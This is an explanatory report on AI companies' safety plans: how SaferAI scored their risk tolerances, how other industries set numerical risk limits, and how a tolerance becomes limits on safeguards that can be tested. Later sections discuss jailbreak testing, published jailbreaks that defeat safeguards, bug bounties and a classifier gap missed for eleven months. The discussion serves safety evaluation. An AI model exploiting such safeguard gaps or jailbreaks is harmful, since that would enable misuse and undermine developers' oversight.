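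Correcting the score would barely change xAI's position, since full marks on this criterion would have added less than one point to its overall 16%. The error matters more for Stelling and colleagues' argument that when one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to call that practice impossible. By scoring xAI at zero, they overlooked the one working example of the practice they wanted. The claim that no company sets a limit was false of the plans xAI published in 2025, but it is true of xAI's current plan because xAI has since deleted the limit.

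Numerical standards were less rare in security. Google DeepMind scored 50% for matching its capability thresholds to security levels on RAND's scale. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are generally more precise about security because they can borrow established methods from the cybersecurity industry, while protection against misuse has no equivalent methods to borrow.

### How far to trust the scores

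Anthropic's 34% is a score against SaferAI's own benchmark, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic did a third of what a reasonable company would do. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The proposal and the scoring study share three authors, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. The companies never agreed to it, and the Seoul commitments that they did sign let them define thresholds without a probability. A critic could fairly reject the benchmark and with it the overall ranking. The finding about tolerances would still hold, because whether a plan contains a probability doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it should contain.

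Individual scores are less reliable because they depend on judgement. For example, OpenAI and xAI were among four companies that scored 50% for their policies on halting development. OpenAI received this score for a firm promise about models at the Critical level, but xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under SaferAI's own rule about hedged wording, xAI should have scored lower. SaferAI also praises Meta for defining its risk thresholds more clearly in numbers than other companies, but scores it 0% for numerical thresholds.

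Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little. Two colleagues reviewed every score after others had assigned it, which is a weaker safeguard than having a second team score the plans from scratch. But SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning, so readers can find and dispute the doubtful cases.

The study also has a conflict of interest, which SaferAI discloses. SaferAI helped to write the plan of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked that plan third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. G42 scored especially well on matters that SaferAI cares about, with 90% each for its management risk committee and its external audits. But it got 7% for risk tolerance, with no credit for numbers, so any favouritism didn't extend to that score. If anything, the case strengthens the finding, because a company that took advice from one of the main advocates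 of numerical tolerances still published a plan without one.

SaferAI looked only at the plans, so it could have missed limits that companies use in private. A private tolerance might well improve a company's decisions, but outsiders couldn't use it to show that the company had broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents would score too low, and one with impressive promises and poor follow-through would score too high. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed to sharing test results. They also scored whether a promise existed, not whether it was good, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold it had set far too high.

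The plans also differed in scope. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing solely on catastrophes. Cohere also explicitly declined to cover some risks on SaferAI's list, including nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Cohere's 8% score partly reflects that disagreement about scope.

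Four of the five leading developers have replaced their safety plans since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also replaced theirs, while OpenAI probably still uses the version that SaferAI scored. The new plans still don't give a figure for acceptable risk.

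### What other graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, regularly publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. The index has 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than safety plans. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the graders credited xAI with "quantitative thresholds", which supports the objection to SaferAI's zero. They also complained that xAI covered too few risks and hadn't explained how a breach would lead to stronger safeguards. They described Meta's thresholds as the only ones based on outcomes, but thought Meta would act too late and hadn't said clearly who would decide.

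All five leading developers had published or updated fuller plans by the time the Future of Life Institute released its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The graders still concluded that the plans "have weak teeth" and "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. They called Anthropic's plan comparatively detailed and praised its commitment to third-party audits, but advised the company to reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

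This is compatible with SaferAI's verdict, though the word "sometimes" makes it sound milder. A "quantitative threshold" can be a figure for a model's abilities, like OpenAI's measure of faster progress, and some plans contain those, whereas SaferAI's starkest result concerns a figure for acceptable risk.

The graders share this complaint but differ more in how they rank the companies. SaferAI put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. The other graders count things like safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI rewarded Meta for spelling out its threat scenarios and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

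The choice of benchmark can change scores even more. In an earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, researchers compared companies with 42 practices that the UK government had set out in October 2023. No company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's highest score is 34%, but the two groups were looking for different things, so the lower score doesn't show that safety plans got worse.

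Any grading scheme requires judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. The paper acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish six levels of quality, and that it weights all criteria equally even though some probably matter more. SaferAI's weights and narrower criteria address some of these problems, but choosing the weights also requires judgement about what is important.

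### Figures that companies removed

If a company doesn't state its risk tolerance, readers can't easily tell whether its rewritten plan accepts more risk. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of several plans and found that some changes made promises less exact. Google DeepMind, for instance, had described one threshold for automated AI research as substantially speeding up progress, such as to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it kept "substantially" but removed the example. It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none.

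Anthropic's first plan included a numerical safety buffer, a margin to ensure that tests caught a dangerous ability before a model fully reached it. SaferAI marked down version 2.2 of the plan for lacking that detail. It also criticised Anthropic for narrowing the list of attackers its security had to withstand, one week before releasing a model that needed that level of security.

Between its draft of February 2025 and its finished plan of August, xAI changed other commitments besides deleting the benchmark limits. In the draft, it committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards, but in the finished plan it said only that it "may" give vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it "may notify" them.

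None of this proves that the companies became less careful. A company might delete a figure because it learned the figure was meaningless, or tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public ones. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a list of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell these cases apart. They cite Anthropic's version 3 as proof that this is feasible. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which looks like a major weakening, but it explained at length why it thought the change was right.

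An explanation is useful, but a stated tolerance would make the old and new standards much easier to compare. If a company raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, readers could see that it had become willing to accept ten times the risk, whatever reasons it gave. When a company redefines "substantially", even a careful reader may not be able to tell whether the standard has become stricter or looser.

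### Decision procedures without a limit

Companies described who makes release decisions much better than what would lead them to decide against a release. According to the tables, ten of the twelve plans scored 50% or more for explaining how the company makes go/no-go decisions, but none gave a probability of harm at which the company would not go ahead.

The final decision usually belongs to senior management. OpenAI's plan makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and version 2.2 of Anthropic's plan left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Independent checks on these people were rare. Nine companies scored at or near 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

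Copying would nevertheless help most with governance. A company that adopted every best practice would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues think this is because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking or nuclear power, but may have to wait for methods of analysing AI risk that don't exist yet.

That explanation works better for missing estimates than for missing tolerances. A company can say what likelihood of catastrophe it would find unacceptable without having the method it would need to estimate how likely its model is to cause one. It may have other reasons for staying silent, such as avoiding the legal liability that Stelling and colleagues note detailed commitments can create.

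Whether the omission is a fault depends partly on the plan's purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish plans that help a company learn how to manage risk from plans that let outsiders hold it to account. They accept that flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning, and cite the view that rigid commitments can distort how it assesses risk. But regulators have begun to treat the plans as commitments they can check, and the researchers conclude that most are too vague for that purpose.

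## How a tolerable level of risk is set

AI developers can draw on the numerical limits on risk that regulators of nuclear power, aviation and industrial safety have published for decades. But these limits vary enormously, some rest on rough assumptions, and regulators mostly use them to guide decisions rather than to make them. Applying any of them to AI still requires deciding how much risk people should have to live with, and who is entitled to decide that.

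### Nuclear power

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparison with the risks that people already run. For the average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, for example, reactor accidents may add a risk of at most 1 in 2 million a year. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

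The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and many industry commenters wanted 1% because they thought 0.1% would be hard to achieve. The goals also depend on the other risks people face, so if roads and homes became safer, reactors would have to become safer too.

The goals guide the NRC but don't bind operators. NRC staff describe them as part of a policy statement that was "not a regulation". The goals mainly influenced the NRC's guidelines for considering whether to require improvements at existing plants.

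### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each possible failure of this kind should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s.

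The British regulators began with the rate of severe accidents, which they put at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures in the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so they set a target of one in 10 million for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard to check that total would have been onerous. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potential catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share of the target:

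1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The famous figure therefore limits the risk from each type of failure, not the total risk of a crash. An aircraft with 300 possible types of catastrophic failure could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the total risk that the British regulators intended.

The one-in-a-billion figure is also only guidance. The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA accepts meeting the figure as one way to help show this. A manufacturer that calculates one in a billion can still fall short of the rule if experience suggests that the failure could happen. The rule also includes a pass-fail criterion that contains no probability. It forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is.

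The FAA provides the numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". It doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, and it excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers have to consider. Excluding sabotage matters for AI because many of the disasters that safety plans address would begin with someone who intends harm.

### Workplace safety in the UK

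The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, a system it first developed for nuclear power stations and describes in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
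| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it for its benefits and is confident that it is under control, though some people might still object.

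HSE has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then used that level as a standard for other sites.

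HSE calls all these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, not "rigid benchmarks". It also says the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most do much better. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE may also act on a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping safety checks.

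HSE comes closest to relying on the numbers alone when someone wants to build houses near a chemical plant. In most such cases, it advises against permission if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and doesn't object on safety grounds if the risk would be below 1 in a million. It looks more closely at cases in between. HSE can be strict here because refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer.

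None of these regulators uses a number to decide every case. But the FAA also has a binding rule against single catastrophic failures, and HSE enforces a legal duty to reduce risk. Their published figures let outsiders notice when a decision departs from the usual standard. A developer that promises only "acceptable" risk in its safety plan gives outsiders neither a binding requirement nor a published figure.

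### Alternatives to a fixed limit

Regulators can also judge a risk without setting a maximum, for example by requiring operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators must then keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefits justify. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have major accidents, makes this a condition for being in the middle band. The requirement keeps pressure on companies to improve after they have met a limit. Without a limit, though, a company could run a very large risk if every remaining safeguard was too expensive.

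Another approach is to compare the new risk with existing ones, as the NRC did. This is easy to explain, but it allows a larger new risk when existing risks are already high. A regulator can also weigh the risk against the benefits. HSE objects that this sets no upper limit on risk, and that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the benefits.

HSE also considers requiring the best available technology in all circumstances, but objects that furniture makers would then need the clean rooms that manufacturers of medicines use. Its own framework combines all of these ideas. The upper limit protects each individual, decisions below that limit depend mostly on comparing costs and benefits, and good practice sets a minimum standard throughout.

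AI companies' plans contain looser versions of these approaches. OpenAI's promise resembles the duty to reduce risk, Google DeepMind's involves a comparison with existing risk, and xAI's 2025 plan allowed for weighing risks against benefits.

### One model, several verdicts

The choice of approach can decide whether a model passes. Suppose that a company wants to release a model with these invented characteristics:

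- It adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. On average, that is 0.05 deaths a year.
- The chance of such an attack without the model is 1 in 100 per year.
- The model's contribution to medicine saves five lives a year.
- An extra filter would halve the added risk and cost £2 million a year.

The limits in the first two rows of the table below are real limits from a survey of regulators. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites the survey. The account of the French summit has the same title.

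| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths at fixed installations and in tunnels: 1 in a billion per year | 50,000 times over the limit | Reject |
| UK limit for 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances: 1 in 10,000 per year | Half the limit | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | The filter costs £80 million for each death it prevents | Probably accept without the filter |
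| Add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk | Adds 0.5% | Reject |
| Add no more than 1% to the existing risk | Adds 0.5% | Accept |
| Benefits must exceed harms | Saves 100 lives for each one it costs | Accept |

Small changes to the facts could reverse some of these verdicts. If the filter cost £20,000 a year, each death prevented would cost £800,000, and a regulator would very likely insist on the filter. If the model wrote advertisements instead of helping doctors, it might fail the comparison of benefits and harms. Neither change would help the model meet the Swiss limit.

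A company that promises "acceptable" risk leaves open which test it will use and how strict that test will be. It could choose the test after seeing the results, and most models would pass at least one.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers set risk limits now but base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

A company can apply a risk limit directly or indirectly. To apply it directly, the company estimates the risk of a release and adds safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. To apply it indirectly, the company uses its threat models to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards, and makes that level its capability threshold.

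They argue that companies need this second process because current capability thresholds mostly reflect what a model could do, not how likely a disaster is. A threshold might be too strict if few criminals could get access to the model, or if society had good defences. Thresholds for different dangers may also be inconsistent, so a company could unknowingly accept, for example, ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. If it stated both limits in expected deaths, it would notice the difference.

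Until estimates of AI risk become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded its limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It might also have to run deeper tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits should play a larger part if estimates improve.

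This is sensible advice, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom. Under the proposal, a company could discover that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is valuable or the estimate seems doubtful. The risk limit would then be one consideration among several, not a pass-fail criterion. The duty to notify somebody is firmer, because a critic with access to the company's records could prove that an internal estimate exceeded the limit and the company told nobody.

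Koessler and colleagues also argue that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They acknowledge that this gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead, and suggest that a regulator could check the estimates or require outside assessors. The company could also ask different people to judge each stage of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen or releasing it, so that no one person can easily steer the final number.

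### What an AI risk limit would have to specify

A percentage alone doesn't define a tolerable level of risk, because the same figure can be strict or lax depending on what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new one permits roughly the same total risk, even though the number is more than three times as high.

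AI has the same problem on a larger scale. If ten companies each released five models, and each model added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 1 in 200 per year, even though every company had met its limit.

The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A company that counted only the harm in the year after release could miss most of the danger. The limit probably also has to cover the whole world, whereas the NRC could focus on the area around a power plant.

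For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they generally prefer a limit on marginal risk, the increase a model causes over a baseline. They would state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if companies included their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

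### Choosing the number for AI

Koessler and colleagues do not specify a tolerable level of risk. They found that regulators in other industries have mostly copied each other's levels. Some regulators have looked at the risks that people accept in activities such as driving, and a few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

The quickest method would be to copy the limits used in other industries. Many regulators use 1 in a million per year for the risk of death to one person, which is close to a standard. Acceptable levels vary much more for disasters, ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year for an accident that kills 1,000 people. HSE warned in its work on nuclear power that the same limits need not apply to every industry, because people accept some risks more readily than others.

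Risk limits copied from other fields can fit the most extreme AI risks badly. Each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe that kills everyone equals the chance of extinction. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would therefore permit roughly a 1% chance of extinction per century, or an average of 800,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people. HSE's limit for disasters is 1 in 5,000 per year for 50 deaths. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion per year, 80 million times stricter than the limit for the public. HSE designed neither limit for this purpose, and it says the disaster limit may not be valid even for a burst dam.

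Similar comparisons can test more modest proposals. SaferAI gave an example of a tolerance in which the chance of more than $500 million in damage is kept below 1% a year. If a life is worth $10 million, that damage is equivalent to 50 deaths, for which HSE's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, so SaferAI's example is 50 times more permissive. That doesn't make it wrong, because people may rightly worry more about deaths than about lost money, and HSE's limit applies to a single industrial site, but anyone who seriously proposed the figure would have to explain the difference.

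Comparing costs and benefits would avoid copying another industry's risk level, and Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators have tried a version of this. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than to the company whose model produced it. Comparing costs and benefits also requires someone to decide how much a life is worth, how to value future generations and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

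### Who should set it

AI companies have no special expertise in these moral and political questions. They also have a conflict of interest, because they earn the revenue from a release while people who never used the model may suffer the harm. HSE's limits reflect a similar concern, allowing workers ten times as much risk as members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe are like those members of the public, since they haven't agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by choosing a different product.

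For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. A regulator can consult the public first, as the NRC did, and elected politicians can overrule it. It would still face practical difficulties. Companies know most about their models and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. To enforce a limit, a regulator might need to produce its own risk estimates. An AI disaster could also happen anywhere, so any national regulator would be accepting risks on behalf of people in other countries.

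Koessler and colleagues, like Stelling and colleagues, point out that companies already choose a tolerable level of risk implicitly. A company that stays silent about that level until a regulator acts is still making the choice, but the people who bear the risk can't see it.

The stronger reason not to publish a number is that people might give it more authority than it deserves. If a large developer announced that it would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, rivals might adopt the figure and regulators might treat it as normal. HSE recognized a milder form of this problem. Its criteria explain how it makes decisions as a regulator, and it asked companies that wanted to copy them to remember that their own position was different. An AI developer could reduce the danger by calling its limit provisional, explaining how it chose the figure, and promising to adopt any stricter limit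 a regulator sets.

Some politicians want the tolerable level of risk to be settled publicly. In November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee lists ten gaps, starting with "Define the harms and acceptable risks", which comes before gaps concerning access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop. This order is logical because, although a regulator could use a power to stop without defining acceptable risk, companies would struggle to predict when it would do so and the public would struggle to judge whether it should have.

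The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had already argued against leaving these decisions to the industry. When the committee announced its inquiry in October, he said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee scrutinises the government but can't make law. In a letter to Byrne in September, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and didn't say what level of risk the government would consider unacceptable.

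## Turning a risk tolerance into tests that can be failed

To test whether it meets a risk tolerance, a developer first has to translate the tolerance into limits on things it can measure, because nobody can directly measure a yearly chance of catastrophe. In the invented example below, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year requires safeguards that fail in no more than 1 attack in 500. To show that, the developer would need about 1,500 test attacks in a row without a failure, and the result would hold only if real attackers behaved like the testers.

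### Pairing a limit on danger with a limit on safeguards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to make this translation, which breaks down into five steps:

1. The developer sets a risk tolerance.
2. It models how the harm would come about, dividing each route into steps whose probability experts can estimate.
3. It chooses a risk indicator, such as a score on a capability test, and sets a limit on it.
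4. It pairs this with a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, and sets the limit that the safeguards must meet once the model reaches the first limit.
5. It uses the model of harm to show that safeguards which meet their limit keep the residual risk within the tolerance.

If the safeguards can't meet their limit, the developer stops development until they can.

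The second step borrows event trees and fault trees from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. For AI, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts what a model would have to do to change the odds at a given step in a tree. For example, experts could identify the hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A set of such tasks would be a better risk indicator than an ordinary benchmark, because experts would have tied the score to a real danger in advance.

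The tolerance, the limit on danger and the limit on safeguards depend on one another, so a developer that fixes any two has also fixed the third. Campos and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can't easily improve them. A developer in that position has to limit its models' capabilities or accept more risk.

Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three kinds of protection. For security, the indicator could be a level on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. For misuse, it could be the number of conversations each month in which users get round the safeguards. The third kind would provide positive evidence that a dangerously capable model won't cause harm, for instance by measuring how much of its neural network researchers can explain. In early 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a method for this third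 kind that gave strong assurance for language models.

In their own fictional example of a full pair, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They don't show how that score and security level lead to that risk, and they concede in a footnote that establishing such links "remains challenging".

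### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone uses its model to cause a mass-casualty event. The model scores 60% on a virology test. Experts estimate that 50 people or groups a year will make a serious attempt to misuse the model, and that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an event if the safeguards fail.

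Without safeguards, the risk would be:

50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 a year

That is 500 times the tolerance. The safeguards can therefore fail in only a small share of attempts:

0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The developer now has a criterion that it can fail. The developer won't release a model that scores 60% or more on the virology test unless the safeguards stop at least 99.8% of serious attempts.

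An exact limit can still be far too weak to meet the tolerance. A requirement to stop 99% of attempts would leave a risk of 0.0005 a year, five times the tolerance. If safeguards failed in 1 attempt in 20, the rate xAI's old limit allowed for its models answering restricted questions, the remaining risk would be 0.0025 a year, 25 times the tolerance.

The same calculation gives a different limit for each level of ability. The table assumes that experts have estimated the danger at four scores and that the number of attempts stays at 50.

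| Virology score | Chance of catastrophe per attempt if safeguards fail | Expected catastrophes a year without safeguards | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 2% |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.02% |

A model that scores 20% meets the tolerance without safeguards, so an inability argument is enough. That score is the natural place for the capability threshold. If a model scores 80%, safeguards that were good enough for the 60% model allow ten times the tolerated risk.

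The developer may also have to split its tolerance among several dangers. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget that a company divides among the abilities it wants to develop. If this developer set aside half of its 1 in 10,000 tolerance for cyberattacks, the acceptable failure rate for biological misuse at a score of 60% would fall to 0.1%.

### How many tests the limit requires

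Suppose that testers attack the safeguards *n* times, that each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that every attack fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough clean trials that safeguards with a failure rate of *p* would have had only a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

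Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For a limit of 0.2%, the developer needs 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 trials with no successful attack to reach 95% confidence. If one attack succeeds, the developer needs about 2,400 trials in total to reach the same confidence.

This test is hard to pass even with good safeguards. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, half of what the tolerance allows, the safeguards would have only a 22% chance of stopping all 1,500 attacks. To pass 90% of the time, they would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 14,000. A developer could reject fewer adequate safeguards by running a larger test that permits a few failures, but it would have to fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand. Otherwise it could keep testing until it passed. Safeguards that fail exactly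 0.2% of the time have a 5% chance of passing each run of 1,500, so a company that ran the whole test 14 times would have more than a 50% chance of passing at least once.

Each trial also has to resemble what the experts were estimating, a serious attempt by a determined person rather than a single question. If a skilled tester needs a working day for each attempt, 1,500 attempts would take one person more than six years. Single questions take much less time to test, but they require a stricter limit. If an attacker asks 100 questions and needs only one to get through, the failure rate per question has to be about 1 in 50,000 to keep the failure rate per attempt at 0.2%. The developer would then need to test 150,000 questions without a failure.

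### Attackers who learn from each other

The formula treats attacks as independent, so one attack's outcome doesn't change the next one's chance of success. But real attackers learn from failed attempts, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it.

Testers can easily overestimate how much independent evidence they have. Suppose their 1,500 attacks consist of 30 techniques, each tried with 50 slightly different wordings. If a technique usually works with all its wordings or with none, the developer has only about 30 independent trials. The formula then shows only that fewer than about 10% of techniques work, 50 times the limit of 0.2%.

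Sharing causes more trouble after release. Suppose the safeguards in the worked example stop every attack until somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the developer uses up its whole yearly tolerance once the safeguards have been down for 0.2% of the year, or about 17.5 hours. A jailbreak that went unfixed for a week would use up nearly ten years' tolerance.

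A developer therefore needs a limit on how long it takes to find and fix vulnerabilities, as well as on how often attacks succeed in testing. In 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards that included monitoring to detect new jailbreaks and procedures for patching them quickly, but it gave no maximum time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Such a gap may not let every attack through, but passing a test before release provides little assurance if a gap can stay open that long.

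The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. But it adds that the company can't give guarantees "about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". This caveat is fair, and it is also a reason to distrust any failure rate from a single round of tests.

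Automation may make large tests practical. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks as effectively as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to break its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison is useful because it measures the system against other attackers. It doesn't give a failure rate, though, since the system could find more jailbreaks than the bounty participants and still miss the one that a real attacker will use. Thousands of attacks from one system may also miss the same weaknesses.

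### Safety margins

A safety margin is a deliberately strict limit that leaves room for error. A developer can apply one to its safeguards, its capability threshold or both.

In the worked example, a tenfold margin on the safeguards would lower the acceptable failure rate from 0.2% to 0.02% and raise the number of clean trials to about 15,000. This would protect against a single tenfold error. If there were 500 serious attempts a year instead of 50, safeguards at the stricter limit would still just meet the tolerance. But if each attempt were also ten times as dangerous as the experts thought, the risk would be ten times the tolerance. The right margin depends on how wrong the estimates are likely to be.

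A margin on capability gives the developer time to act as models improve between tests and users find better ways to use them after release. Stelling and colleagues want margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. In the example, the developer might apply the safeguards for a 60% score to any model that scores 50%.

The buffer in Anthropic's first plan, from 2023, was a margin of this kind, set at a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It then dropped the figure, explaining that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be.

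That explanation is credible, but uncertainty about the right margin is usually a reason for a larger one. Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models. An outsider could have asked whether a test established the sixfold buffer, but would find it much harder to show that an informal estimate left too small a margin.

### How a good test goes bad

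Some limits are too loose from the start, for instance because the developer picked figures its model and safeguards already met. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because there is less pressure to meet a release date then. If a developer published its calculation along with its limits, critics could also check whether the limits followed from the tolerance.

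Limits that were right at first can become wrong as the risk changes. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A test of what a model learned in training might once have been a reasonable guide to biological risk, but a user can now supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The model could therefore become more useful to an attacker while its score stayed the same. Better tools can have a similar effect. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests after release and also to monitor the outside world, for instance by tracking how much criminals use AI.

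Developers can also train to the test, deliberately or not. If engineers improve a filter by showing it the same attacks that testers will later use, the filter may learn to recognise those attacks without getting much better at stopping new ones. It helps to keep the test attacks secret from the engineers and to replace them regularly. But each replacement makes it harder to compare results over time, and a company that controls the replacements could use them to make the test easier.

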